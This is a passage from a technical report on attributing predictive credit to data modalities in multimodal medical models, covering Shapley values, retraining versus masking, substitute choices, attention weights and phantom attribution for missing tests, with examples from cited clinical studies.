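The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this average in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are modalities, and a coalition S is any subset of them. The value v(S) is the performance of a model trained on only the modalities in S. With k modalities, the Shapley value of modality i is

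φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks modality i, and |S| is the number of modalities in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the modalities in which exactly the members of S come before i. For the metabolite panel, the formula gives 0.16/3 + 0.10/6 + 0.02/6 + 0.01/3, which is 0.077.

Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four axioms, which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) restates for models whose inputs are the players:

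- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gain, which is 0.77 − 0.50 = 0.27 in the example.
- Symmetry: two modalities that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Null player: a modality that never changes performance gets zero.
- Linearity: if a performance measure is the sum of two parts, a modality's credit is the sum of its credits for the parts. Log-loss summed over patients behaves this way, so a modality's credit across two hospitals is the sum of its credits in each. The AUC of the pooled patients does not, because it also compares patients from different hospitals.

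### Which test to leave out

The metabolite panel has a higher Shapley value than the polygenic score, 0.077 against 0.067. But removing the panel from the full model lowers performance by only 0.01, while removing the polygenic score lowers it by 0.05. The panel's Shapley value is high because it predicts well alone, so it adds a lot in the orderings where it enters the model early. Removing it from the full model makes little difference because the scan provides most of the same information.

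The metabolite panel and the scan have the two highest Shapley values, and together they give an AUC of 0.72. A hospital that could afford only two of the three tests would do better with the polygenic score and the scan, which give an AUC of 0.76.

With three modalities, the difference between two Shapley values reduces to two comparisons:

φ_metabolomic − φ_genomic = ½ × (0.66 − 0.60) + ½ × (0.72 − 0.76) = 0.01

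The panel outperforms the other test by 0.06 when each is used alone, but trails it by 0.04 when each is added to the scan. A hospital that already has the scan needs only the second comparison. Shapley values divide credit for performance already achieved, but they don't show which test a team can omit. To find that out, the team has to compare the full model with models that each leave out one test.

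The same thing happens in real data. With age and sex as the baseline, the C-indices in Wang and colleagues' pancreatic cancer study give Shapley values of about 0.027 for the clinical variables, 0.014 for the polygenic score and 0.006 for the metabolite score. The metabolite score's Shapley value exceeds even the upper limit of 0.005 for the drop in C-index if a clinic left it out.

### Starting point, metric and grouping

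In the invented example, the metabolite panel's lead over the polygenic score disappears under several other reasonable calculations. Each row below gives the share of total credit.

| Calculation | Genomic | Metabolomic | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all orders | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| AUC, ignoring each modality's gain when it comes first | 29% | 20% | 51% |
| Squared separation instead of AUC | 27% | 22% | 52% |
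| AUC, with the scan entered as two identical modalities | 24% | 21% | 55% |

The second row leaves out the empty coalition, a model with no data. In the ordinary calculation with three modalities, each modality's gain over that model has a weight of one third in its average, although doctors always have some information about a patient. A better solution is to include the clinical baseline in every coalition. The value of the empty coalition is then the baseline's performance, and the Shapley values divide only the gain from the new tests. The pancreatic cancer calculation does this with age and sex. If a team instead treats the clinical data as another player, the Shapley values will assign those data part of the credit for any predictive information they share with the new tests.

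The third row uses a different metric. If a model's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in people who fall ill and people who don't, an AUC corresponds to a distance d between the two groups' means, measured in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.60 gives d² = 0.13, and an AUC of 0.77 gives d² = 1.09. For a rare disease, the improvement in log-loss is roughly proportional to d². The same increase in d² raises AUC less when AUC is already high, so AUC understates gains from data added late in the order, where most of the polygenic score's advantage over the metabolite panel occurs.

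For a continuous outcome such as a memory score, the usual metric is explained variance. For a binary outcome, accuracy is a poor choice when one class is much more common than the other, because a model with no data can score well by always predicting the common class, which leaves little improvement to divide among the modalities.

The last row splits the scan into two modalities with identical contents, as might happen if a team entered two sets of features from the same images. Imaging then gets more credit in total, because one of the two copies tends to be added early, but each copy gets only 27%. A team can therefore change the ranking by redrawing the boundaries between modalities, so it needs to set these boundaries before calculating the values.

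### Retraining or masking

Training a separate model for every coalition takes a lot of computation, so many researchers train one model and mask the modalities missing from each coalition by replacing their inputs with substitute values. This measures how much that model relies on each modality, not the modality's added value.

Masking whole modalities began in research on images and text. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) replaced the image in each test case with one from another randomly chosen case and measured how much accuracy fell. They divided this drop by the model's original accuracy to compare models. To compare tasks, they instead divided it by the difference between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

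The most accurate of three models on a benchmark of questions about pictures had the lowest image score. When Gat and colleagues swapped the pictures paired with yes/no questions, this model's accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 82.5%, so it was answering almost entirely from the wording. On a test about social situations in videos, a model given only the proposed answer was right 68.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original model, which was given the video, question and answer.

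The perceptual score removes one modality while all the others stay in place, so it resembles the gain from adding a modality last. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, averaged over coalitions instead. They used accuracy as the value, replaced a missing modality with zeros, and gave the empty coalition the accuracy of always guessing the commonest class. With two modalities, the SHAPE score is

[v(both) − v(other alone) + v(this one alone) − v(neither)] / [2 × v(both)]

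Hu and colleagues write that the perceptual score and SHAPE agree when there are only two modalities, but their own results show a difference. In one task, a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, and the researchers treated the two sentences as modalities. For an early-fusion model, the first sentence had a perceptual score of 42.9 and a SHAPE score of 21.3. The first sentence was almost useless without the second, so the averaging in SHAPE halved its score.

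Their experiments also show how much the SHAPE score depends on the model. With late fusion, the first sentence's score fell to 6.4, and accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.8%. The sentences were the same, so the score fell because late fusion could not combine them. When the task was to judge the mood of tweets, the pictures scored between 0.0 and 0.5 with every fusion method. Text alone was 94.9% accurate, and no fused model exceeded 95.4%, so the pictures probably did add very little.

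Clinical researchers now use masking too. *Lluna* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for one fixed model and finds that clinical inputs have the highest value on data from ADNI, the Alzheimer's disease cohort. The paper states that these values measure how the model uses its inputs, and that retraining without a modality could give different values.

The choice of substitute also affects the Shapley values. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) compares two reference points for a model with six modalities: the prediction when every modality takes its average value, and the average prediction over a sample of real participants. The two led to different Shapley values when the model filled in missing modalities with their averages. A nonlinear model's prediction for an average patient generally differs from its average prediction.

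### Training every combination

The number of coalitions doubles with each extra modality. The UK Biobank mortality study, with 23 modalities, would therefore have about 8.4 million coalitions, and each would need its own model for every fold and random seed.

Soenksen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*, show that it is feasible to train a model on every combination of data sources. They drew 11 sources from the hospital records of 6,485 patients in Boston, covering four modalities: tables, time series, written notes and chest X-rays. They trained 2,047 models to predict death within 48 hours, one for each combination of sources, and another 2,047 to predict discharge. For each of ten chest diagnoses, they trained 1,023 models, leaving out the radiology notes because the correct answers had come from them. The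 total was 14,324 models.

Using the AUC as the value and 0.5 for the empty coalition, they found that images contributed most to the chest diagnoses, while time series contributed most to predicting death and discharge. Every modality contributed positively, but the gains shrank as more were added. The result for images is unsurprising, since radiologists had made the chest diagnoses from the X-rays.

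Comparisons between modalities are less certain, because Soenksen and colleagues defined a modality's value as the average AUC of the models built from its sources. A modality with one good source and two poor ones therefore gets a lower value than a model using all three might achieve. Four of the 11 sources were also different summaries of the same chest X-rays, so the single-source values split the credit for those X-rays among four sources.

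*Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration, Pathway Activity Inference* (Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a variant of the method to six types of molecular data from breast tumours: gene expression, proteins, microRNA, DNA methylation, mutations and changes in gene copy number. The network has a separate encoder for each biological pathway, a set of genes that work together. Each encoder receives only the measurements linked to its pathway and compresses them into one activity score. Simple regressions then use these scores to predict tumour subtype or survival.

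They trained all 63 combinations of layers with each of three fusion methods. For each layer, they calculated the gain in AUC or C-index from adding it to each of the 31 non-empty coalitions that lacked it, and reported the median. The median is less sensitive than the mean to a few failed models, but the medians no longer add up to the total gain. The median also counts every coalition equally, so the gain from adding a layer last is one value among 31. In a true Shapley value with six layers, that gain would have a weight of one-sixth.

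Gene expression was the only layer that consistently improved subtype prediction, which was almost inevitable because the subtypes are defined by gene expression. Mutations made subtype prediction much worse under early fusion, but late fusion prevented most of this decline. For survival, proteins had the highest median gain, followed by gene expression and microRNA. Only one fusion method, which averaged the pathway scores from separate networks, gave consistently positive survival gains for all six layers.

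Proteins, gene expression and microRNA contributed the most overall, but as in the invented example, combining only the highest-ranked modalities did not give the best performance on any task. Avelar and colleagues could not test the combinations in a second cohort because it lacked several of the modalities, and they warn against extrapolating beyond their model and setting.

When there are too many coalitions to train a model for each, researchers can sample them. In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng (2020) draw coalitions at random, favouring very small and very large ones, and train a model for each one drawn. A weighted regression then finds the credits that best reproduce the models' performance. They prove that if the number of draws grows in proportion to the number of patients, the error from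 sampling coalitions stays comparable to the error from sampling patients. The number of draws therefore doesn't need to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

They demonstrated this by predicting hospital deaths from 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 variables. There are about 137 billion possible subsets of 37 variables, but the method required models for only 119 of them and took two hours. The same approach works for groups of variables, so it could be used in a study with 20 modalities. With three to six modalities, researchers can train a model on every combination.

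### Sampling noise

Each Shapley value is calculated from the estimated performance of many models. In the invented example, suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.02, as it would with about 200 events and many more patients without events. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.01 between the metabolite panel and the polygenic score would also have a standard error of 0.02. The actual standard error would be lower because the models are tested on the same patients, but it would have to be about 0.005 for the difference to be significant.

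The remedy is to report a confidence interval for every Shapley value. A team with trained models and a separate test set can use the paired bootstrap, recalculating the Shapley values on each resample. Williamson and Feng derive intervals that also account for the uncertainty from sampling coalitions. Their intervals were quite wide even with 4,000 patients.

In a comparison of 37 variables, Shapley values computed by retraining ranked the variables more consistently across model types than SHAP did. SHAP is a common method that applies Shapley values to a trained model's individual predictions. The rank correlation between boosted trees and neural networks was 0.71 with retraining and 0.37 with SHAP.

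Testing the top-ranked input on the same patients used to rank it is also a problem, because noise helped put it at the top. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) develops a test that accounts for this by calculating p-values conditional on the input having been selected.

Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, deal with a different kind of uncertainty, which is how much a modality's contribution varies from patient to patient. Their method has four steps:

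1. Train a model for every coalition on half the patients.
2. For each patient in the other half, calculate how much each coalition reduces the prediction error compared with using no modality, and convert these reductions into Shapley values for that patient.
3. Fit curves that predict a low and a high quantile of those values from the patient's characteristics.
4. For a new patient, report the range between the two curves.

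The range is a conformal Shapley interval. Conformal methods set the width of an interval from results on patients held out of training, without assuming a particular distribution. For each patient, the researchers then select the modalities with the highest upper limits above zero, up to a chosen number. In simulated data with ten modalities, this approach performed nearly as well as the full model while using far fewer modalities.

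They also applied the method to 557 people from ADNI, predicting a score for memory and thinking from amyloid, tau (another protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease) and cortical thickness on MRI. The intervals depended on age, sex, education, diagnosis and APOE genotype, all of which a clinic could know before ordering a scan. Performance rose quickly up to two modalities, then levelled off or fell slightly.

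The same paper's evidence on which modalities matter in which subgroups is much weaker. Tau and MRI were significant for women (p = 0.014 and p = 0.0002), while both had p-values of 1.00 for men. The test is one-sided, so a p-value of 1.00 means the estimated contribution was clearly negative. Adding tau data can't reduce the information available about men's memory, so the negative estimate is probably due to overfitting by models trained on only 175 people.

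The test also treats many points on one fitted curve as separate observations, which probably makes the p-values too small, and Chandy and colleagues ran it 36 times. They cite clinical studies that fit many of the patterns, but the patterns still need testing in new patients.

Their conformal intervals describe the spread among patients for one set of trained models, so they would stay wide even in a huge study if patients really differed. They can't show whether a modality's average contribution is above zero, so they don't replace Williamson and Feng's intervals.

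### Redundant modalities and causes

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue that Shapley values require much more computation than leaving out one input at a time and offer little extra benefit. They object partly to how Shapley values treat overlapping inputs. If several inputs are copies of one another, each gets an equal share of the credit, and with enough copies all of them look unimportant.

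Williamson and Feng see this sharing as an advantage. A leave-one-out analysis scores two duplicated inputs at zero each, so a reader might discard both. Shapley values at least show that the pair is informative. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree but doubt that this solves the problem, since the reader still can't tell how each input matters.

The invented cases of the duplicated liver-fat tests and the two markers that are informative only together support their doubt. Each liver-fat test has a Shapley value of 0.15 and each marker has a value of 0.25. A clinic can drop one of the liver-fat tests without losing predictive performance, but dropping one of the markers makes the other uninformative. The Shapley values alone don't distinguish the two cases, which requires a measure of interaction such as the Shapley interaction index.

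One alternative is to estimate how important a modality would be if it were independent of the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman define such a measure, but it requires predictions for combinations of data that hardly any patient has, such as a very fatty liver with a normal blood panel, and models extrapolate badly to those combinations. Verdinelli and Wasserman instead recommend rescaling the leave-one-out measure or leaving out groups of correlated inputs together. An analysis by modality already does much of that grouping.

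They also question the axioms. Most coalitions produce poor models, and they see no reason why an input's importance should depend on how it performs in those. This objection is stronger for single variables than for modalities, because no clinic would predict diabetes from an arbitrary 17 of 249 metabolites, but many clinics have blood tests and no MRI scanner. The Shapley formula does, however, give equal weight to every order in which modalities can be added, and clinics almost always do blood tests before scans. A health service could reasonably prefer to average over only the orders that occur in practice.

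Shapley values have no causal meaning either. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that irrelevant inputs can receive credit. The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this, because it assigns zero credit only to inputs that add nothing to any coalition, and an input that merely correlates with a cause improves prediction in every coalition that lacks the cause.

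In a simulation by Williamson and Feng, a variable that did not affect the outcome had a true Shapley value of 0.04 on the explained-variance scale, because it had a correlation of 0.7 with one that did. They caution against interpreting Shapley values causally. A metabolite that rises because of a hidden tumour could have a large Shapley value for predicting cancer, even though lowering it would not prevent the disease.

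With three modalities, the Shapley values add no information to the eight AUCs. The AUCs show how much each modality improves prediction on its own, how much the AUC falls when it is dropped, and which pair predicts best. None of this can be recovered from the three Shapley values. Shapley values become more useful with six or ten modalities, when there are too many AUCs to read through.

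## Measuring how much a trained model relies on each modality

Training a new model for every combination of modalities measures how much information the data contain. But a hospital that has bought a finished model needs to measure how much that model relies on each modality, because the model may not use the hospital's scans even if they are informative.

A model's reliance on a modality is specific to its trained weights and may differ in another model built from the same data. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compares networks that combine brain MRI with clinical variables. One network concatenates the features learned from each modality, while another uses cross-attention, which lets the features of one modality weight those of the other. The clinical variables had different SHAP values in the two networks, even for the same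 patients.

### Shuffling a modality across patients

A simple method is to shuffle a whole modality, much as Gat and colleagues did for their perceptual score:

1. Calculate the model's AUC on the test patients.
2. Give each patient the complete scan of another patient, chosen at random, and leave the other data alone.
3. Recalculate the AUC with the same model.
4. Repeat with many shuffles and average the fall in AUC.

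The analyst has to shuffle all of the scan's measurements together, keeping each patient's set intact. If they shuffled liver fat and liver volume one at a time, each could partly stand in for the other, and the scan's total effect would stay hidden. The fall in performance can be negative if the model does better with the shuffled data.

An analyst can also blank out a modality. *Multimodal Fusion Methods for Whole-Slide Images and Clinical Data* (2026) does this for models that predict remission in inflammatory bowel disease. It replaces the 256 numbers that summarise each patient's biopsy slides with zeros and measures the fall in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies in the two outcome groups. Depending on the prediction task, 21% to 50% of the fusion methods lost no balanced accuracy.

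The best method for each task lost between 0.06 and 0.23 without the slides. These losses seem to suggest that good models use the slides, though some of this pattern would appear by chance. The best methods were picked by their scores on the same test patients, and a lucky score with the slides raises both a method's rank and its apparent loss without them.

### What to put in the scan's place

The duplicated liver-fat tests from the start of the report show that the choice of substitute can change the result completely. The blood marker and the scan both have the value z, and three models combine them in different ways to give the same score, 2z. Suppose the disease is rare and z is normally distributed with equal spread in people with and without the disease. Another patient's scan has the value r.

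| What replaces the scan | Blood + scan | 2 × blood | 3 × blood − scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2z, AUC 0.80 | 2z, AUC 0.80 | 2z, AUC 0.80 |
| The average scan | z, AUC 0.80 | 2z, AUC 0.80 | 3z, AUC 0.80 |
| Another patient's scan | z + r, AUC 0.72 | 2z, AUC 0.80 | 3z − r, AUC 0.79 |
| The scan value predicted from the blood marker | 2z, AUC 0.80 | 2z, AUC 0.80 | 2z, AUC 0.80 |

Replacing each patient's scan with the average scan never changes the AUC, because the patients stay in the same order. The scores change in two of the models, so a measure based on the scores would detect the reliance that the AUC misses. Substituting another patient's scan adds noise, and the AUC falls most in the model that gives the scan the most positive weight. Replacing the scan with the value predicted from the blood marker changes nothing, because the marker already contains all the information in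 the scan.

Each substitute therefore suits a different question:

- Zeros show how the model responds to a blank input. This is a fair test if the model learned during training that zeros mean "missing". Otherwise the model may respond strangely to an input unlike any it has seen.
- Averages show how the prediction changes when the patient's scan is treated as typical. This works well for single measurements, but the average of many scans is a blur that resembles no patient.
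- Another patient's data show how much the prediction depends on having the right person's scan. Each scan is realistic, but the combination may not be, such as a very heavy patient with a thin person's abdominal MRI.
- Conditional draws are plausible scans generated from the patient's other data. They show what the model takes from the scan beyond what the other modalities already imply. The analyst needs a second model to generate them, and its errors affect the result.

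The effect of shuffling also depends on whose scan each patient receives. In the blood + scan model, the AUC rises to 0.88 if each patient gets the scan of someone with the same outcome, because the blood marker and the scan then act as two independent measurements. The AUC falls to 0.50 if the scans come from patients with the opposite outcome. A random shuffle mixes both kinds of swap. Hu and colleagues warn that the two effects can cancel out, and they propose scoring them separately.

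*On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) used only opposite-outcome swaps. It tested six vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words, on 10,000 chest X-rays with radiology reports and 2,000 retinal images with clinical notes. Swapping the text made most of one model's correct chest X-ray answers wrong, while swapping images generally had little effect.

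Radiologists write their reports after looking at the X-ray, so relying on the text is sensible when the two agree. The experiment shows which source the models rely on when the report and image conflict. The result matters if a hospital attaches the wrong report to an image, but it doesn't show that the models would perform better if they relied more on the images.

### Shapley values for a single prediction

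In SHAP, the value of a coalition of modalities is the risk the model predicts for one patient when it receives that patient's real data for those modalities and substitute data for the others. Three modalities require eight predictions, one for each coalition, all from the same model. The resulting Shapley values add up to the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a reference prediction made without any of the patient's data. *Feature Importance to Explain Multimodal Prediction Models* (2024) uses Shapley values in this way to explain predictions of death after hip-fracture surgery, for single patients and overall.

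The modality-level version began with Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, who studied models of images and text. They treated every word and every image patch as a separate player, calculated a Shapley value φ for each, and added up the absolute values within each modality. The share of text was then

Σ|φ_text| / (Σ|φ_text| + Σ|φ_image|)

Taking the absolute value of each input's effect before adding them prevents opposite effects from cancelling. Suppose a scan raises a patient's predicted risk by 6 percentage points, one metabolite raises it by 8 and another lowers it by 7. If the analyst adds the signed values first, the metabolites' net effect is 1 point and the scan's share is 6/7, or 86%. With absolute values, the scan's share is 6/21, or 29%. The first share reflects how far each test moved the prediction overall, and the second how strongly the model responded to individual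 measurements.

The number of pieces each modality is split into can also affect its share. Parcalabescu and Frank matched the number of image patches to the length of the text, usually with 16 patches. A clinical team can't match the numbers this way with one polygenic score and 249 metabolites. Treating each modality as a single player is simpler and requires fewer predictions.

Parcalabescu and Frank measured outputs because accuracy can fail to show that a model relies on a modality. If a model misreads an image and gives the wrong answer, the answer may still be wrong after the image is removed, so accuracy doesn't change even though the model used the image. In their experiments, the share of text had almost no correlation with accuracy. One model failed completely at matching captions to images, always giving the same answer, yet had a text share of about 62%. An output-based share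 can therefore show what influences a model, but an analyst also needs a performance measure to find out whether that influence helps.

### Adding up gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Integrated gradients extend this to a large change, from a reference input b to the patient's data x. The credit for input j is

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × the average gradient of the output with respect to input j along the straight line from b to x

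The credits add up to the difference between the two predictions, so an analyst can sum them within each modality. Unlike SHAP, the method doesn't test coalitions, but it needs access to the model's internal calculations.

As with masking, researchers have to choose the reference. *When Slides Met Scans* (2026) uses integrated gradients to explain a model that predicts death from kidney cancer using pathology slides and CT scans. Its reference replaces the content of both with averages across patients but keeps the number and position of each patient's CT pieces. Any risk the model infers from the number of pieces is therefore part of the reference prediction and isn't credited to the CT scan. The researchers also fitted the model to all 210 patients and explained its predictions for the same people, so some of the credit may reflect patterns that wouldn't hold in new patients.

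*PiCME* (2025) instead uses zeros as the reference for models trained on hospital records. Discharge notes received the most attribution for predicting both death in hospital and the patient's conditions, and time-series measurements received much less. Doctors write discharge notes at the end of a stay, so a note may reveal whether the patient died. A high attribution could therefore come from either useful predictive information or a leaked outcome.

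### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

Many fused networks contain attention layers, which combine pieces of the input using weights that add up to one. A high weight doesn't show that the model relies on a piece of the input, because the predictions might barely change if someone removed it. *Federated Transformer-GNN for Privacy-Preserving Brain Tumor Localization with Modality-Level Explainability* (2026) uses these weights to measure the importance of four kinds of MRI sequence, averaging the attention to each one and testing whether the averages differ. A significant difference shows that the model weights the sequences differently, but not that its predictions depend most on the sequence with the highest weight.

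An attention layer multiplies each input's weight by its signal, so the input with the highest weight doesn't always contribute most to the output. An image with a weight of 0.9 and a signal of 0.1 adds 0.09, while a blood test with a weight of 0.1 and a signal of 5 adds 0.5. Parcalabescu and Frank compare this to a pinch of salt, which makes up little of a meal but changes its taste. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a test lowered the predicted risk.

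Most networks have several attention layers, each with several sets of attention weights, and there is no agreed way to combine these weights into one share per modality. After the first cross-attention layer, the features at an image's position may contain information from the text. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) adds that masking a region with high attention may leave the prediction unchanged. An analyst who can run the model with that region masked can measure the effect directly, without using attention weights.

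### Three medical tasks and several collapsed models

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, used occlusion to compare fused networks on three medical tasks. Their method masks a small part of the input at a time:

1. Predict the outcome from the patient's full data.
2. Divide each modality into parts, such as image patches, words or columns of a table.
3. Replace one part with a substitute, usually an average, and record the absolute change in the output.
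4. Add up the changes for all parts of a modality and average them over patients.
5. Divide each modality's total by the sum of the totals, so that the shares add up to 100%.

The chest X-ray task used images and radiology reports from 3,677 patients to detect 12 chest conditions, medical devices or a normal result. The retinal task combined 16,266 photographs with seven patient variables to detect eye diseases. The cancer task used CT outlines of head and neck tumours and nine clinical variables from 444 patients to predict relapse.

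Each network used one of two common image encoders, ResNet or ViT. For the other data, it used either LLaMA II (a large language model) or an MLP (a small general-purpose network). The performance columns show the AUC for the first two tasks and the C-index for the third.

| Task and fused network | Image share | Share of other data | Fused | Image alone | Other data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
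| Chest, ResNet + LLaMA II | 18% | 82% | 0.927 | 0.677 | 0.941 |
| Chest, ViT + LLaMA II | 13% | 87% | 0.966 | 0.629 | 0.941 |
| Chest, ResNet + MLP | 59% | 41% | 0.892 | 0.677 | 0.921 |
| Chest, ViT + MLP | 2% | 98% | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Retina, ResNet + MLP | 92% | 8% | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
| Retina, ViT + MLP | 67% | 33% | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| Cancer, ResNet + MLP | 65% | 35% | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
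| Cancer, ViT + MLP | 0% | 100% | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

Gapp and colleagues identify two cases of unimodal collapse, in which a fused model uses one modality and ignores the rest. Both involve ViT + MLP, which almost ignored the chest X-rays and completely ignored the tumour images. The ResNet + MLP model for retinal disease also relied heavily on one modality, the photographs, which had a 92% share.

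The cancer model's collapse was clearly a fault, because the fused model effectively used only clinical data although the images were more informative. The images alone reached a C-index of 0.678, compared with 0.605 for the fused model. The scores are also noisy. The fused model scored 0.033 higher than the model trained on clinical data alone, but with 89 test patients, a gap of that size can arise without any contribution from the images.

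The shares depend strongly on how finely the analyst divides the data. For the chest X-ray ResNet + MLP model, Gapp and colleagues found an image share of 59% when they masked 196 image patches and each word separately. The image share fell to 24% when they divided the image and the text into 16 parts each, which reversed the ranking of the modalities even though the model was the same.

They recommend splitting every modality into the same number of parts, set by the modality that allows the fewest. This is a reasonable convention, but masking one part at a time can still miss information that several parts share, because the remaining parts supply it. It would be safer to also mask each whole modality and check whether the ranking holds.

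### High reliance without added value, and the reverse

Gapp and colleagues suggest that their shares may reflect how well each modality predicts alone, though they note they haven't formally validated this. The table contains clear exceptions. In the chest X-ray ResNet + MLP model, the image had a share of 24% or 59%, depending on the masks, but the fused model scored 0.029 lower than the text alone. In the cancer ResNet + MLP model, the clinical data had a share of 35%, but adding them to the images didn't improve the C-index.

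A model can rely on a modality that adds nothing. The modality may duplicate information available elsewhere, as the second liver-fat test does, or the model may have fitted noise in it, which makes new predictions worse.

Low reliance can also accompany a substantial gain. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Pan-Cancer Integrative Histology-Genomic Analysis via Interpretable Multimodal Deep Learning*, combined pathology slides with molecular data from 5,720 patients with 14 types of cancer. On average, slides received only 10% of the integrated-gradient credit. For two kidney cancers, the slides nevertheless improved prediction:

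| Cancer | Slides' share of credit | Molecular data alone | Slides alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cell kidney cancer | 8.9% | 0.665 | 0.567 | 0.711 |
| Papillary kidney cancer | 16.5% | 0.707 | 0.539 | 0.811 |

These were two of the largest gains among the 14 cancers, and the confidence intervals of the fused and molecular models overlap, so the true gains may be smaller. But a modality with a small share can still improve the model. The share measures how much a modality changes the predictions, while the C-index measures how well the predictions rank patients by risk. Small changes to the predictions for patients with similar predicted risks can improve the ranking more than a large change that repeats information from the other modality.

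In the extreme case, a collapsed model does not rely on one modality at all, though a better-trained model might gain a lot from that modality's data.

### When ignoring a modality is a problem

A model can rely more on one modality than another without being faulty. If a scan adds no useful information to a blood test, a good model may ignore the scan. Ignoring it is a problem if a better model could use the scan to improve prediction, or if the blood test is sometimes missing.

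*UniMod* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. An ordinary fused model of chest X-rays and text had an AUC of 0.91 when it received only the text and 0.33 when it received only the image. The image-only score was probably low because the model had never learned to use images without text, and the missing text made the input unlike its training data. The images were unlikely to be misleading enough to explain a score below chance. UniMod, which trains the image and text encoders to be useful separately as well as together, reduced the gap between the two scores from 0.58 to 0.06.

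A model may also rely mostly on text because the text contains the diagnosis it is meant to predict. In *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning*, a text-only model reached an AUC of 0.9955 for chest X-ray diagnoses. The researchers warn that reports may contain the same diagnostic information as the labels, though they didn't measure how much this raised the score. If it did, forcing the model to use the images more would not remove that information from the reports.

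Averages can also hide harm to individual patients, so *Loud or Silent?* (2026) counts how often a missing modality moves a prediction across a clinical decision threshold. In a test with heart ultrasound, electrocardiograms and simulated laboratory data, removing the ultrasound caused many such errors. This count is closer to what a clinician needs to know than average loss is, and two models with the same average loss could differ greatly on it.

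### Credit for tests the patient never had

Many patients lack some of the tests on which a model was trained. The software may fill the gap with an average or another placeholder, and an attribution method can then give credit to a test that nobody performed. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) calls this phantom attribution and defines it as

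sum of |φ| over the absent modalities / sum of |φ| over all modalities

Here φ is a modality's Shapley value for one prediction. The measure is zero if all the credit goes to data available for that patient.

Kamalov studied 307 people from ADNI with mild cognitive impairment and complete data, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The model always received demographic data and cognitive test results, while he hid every subset of four costly modalities: MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid tests and APOE genotype. He compared five ways of handling the hidden data, using the average prediction for a sample of real participants as the reference.

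| Treatment of a missing test | AUC with tests missing | Credit given to missing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the average | 0.881 | 18% |
| Fill in 20 sets of values predicted from the other data | 0.892 | 23% |
| Fill in the average and add a "missing" flag | 0.897 | 12% |
| Use a learned placeholder | 0.893 | 14% |
| Remove the test from the network's input | 0.895 | 13% |

All five models predicted about equally well, so a team choosing between them by AUC would not notice that their explanations differed. When one test was missing, it still received 5% to 10% of the credit, and when all four were missing, they together received 28% to 45%. Amyloid PET, the test most often missing in the wider group of eligible participants, received the most credit when missing.

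Filling in averages no longer seemed to produce any phantom attribution when the reference was changed to the prediction for an average participant, because the filled-in values were the same as that participant's.

A missing test can still receive credit even when it is removed from the network, because its absence can move the prediction away from the reference and the Shapley calculation assigns that movement to the test. The credit correctly describes an effect of the test's absence, but a doctor who sees "amyloid PET: 15%" will probably assume that the patient had a scan.

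Kamalov also restored each hidden test and recalculated the prediction. Depending on how the model handled missing data, restoring the PET result changed the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, while restoring genotype did so in only 3% to 10%. This measure is more useful than a share of credit to a doctor deciding which test to order, although a change in the prediction isn't necessarily an improvement.

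The same study had four language models write 51,200 explanations of the attributions. The three open models acknowledged missing tests in 48% of cases without being asked and in 88% when the prompt named the missing tests. However, only 27% to 41% of their claims about whether a missing test would change the prediction were correct. When software checked these claims against the prediction model and sent errors back for revision, accuracy rose to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a proprietary model.

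*Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) generates a missing modality from the others. Every modality received less credit when generated than when observed. This reduction is appropriate, but arguably all the credit should go to the observed modalities, because the generated data contain nothing about the patient beyond what those modalities supplied.

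### When ordering a test predicts the outcome

In routine care, doctors order tests for a reason, so the presence of a result can be informative whatever the result is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a scan because their doctors are worried, and 15% of them fall ill, compared with 5% of the other 800. A model whose only input is whether each patient had a scan would reach an AUC of 0.62.

If an analyst replaces a scan with a "missing" placeholder, the model loses both the image and the information that a doctor ordered it. The fall in performance therefore partly reflects the doctor's judgement. To measure the contribution of the images alone, the analyst can shuffle scans among the patients who had one, leaving the record of who was scanned unchanged. Any fall in performance then comes from the content of the images. This distinction matters if the hospital plans to scan everyone, because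 having a scan would then no longer predict anything.

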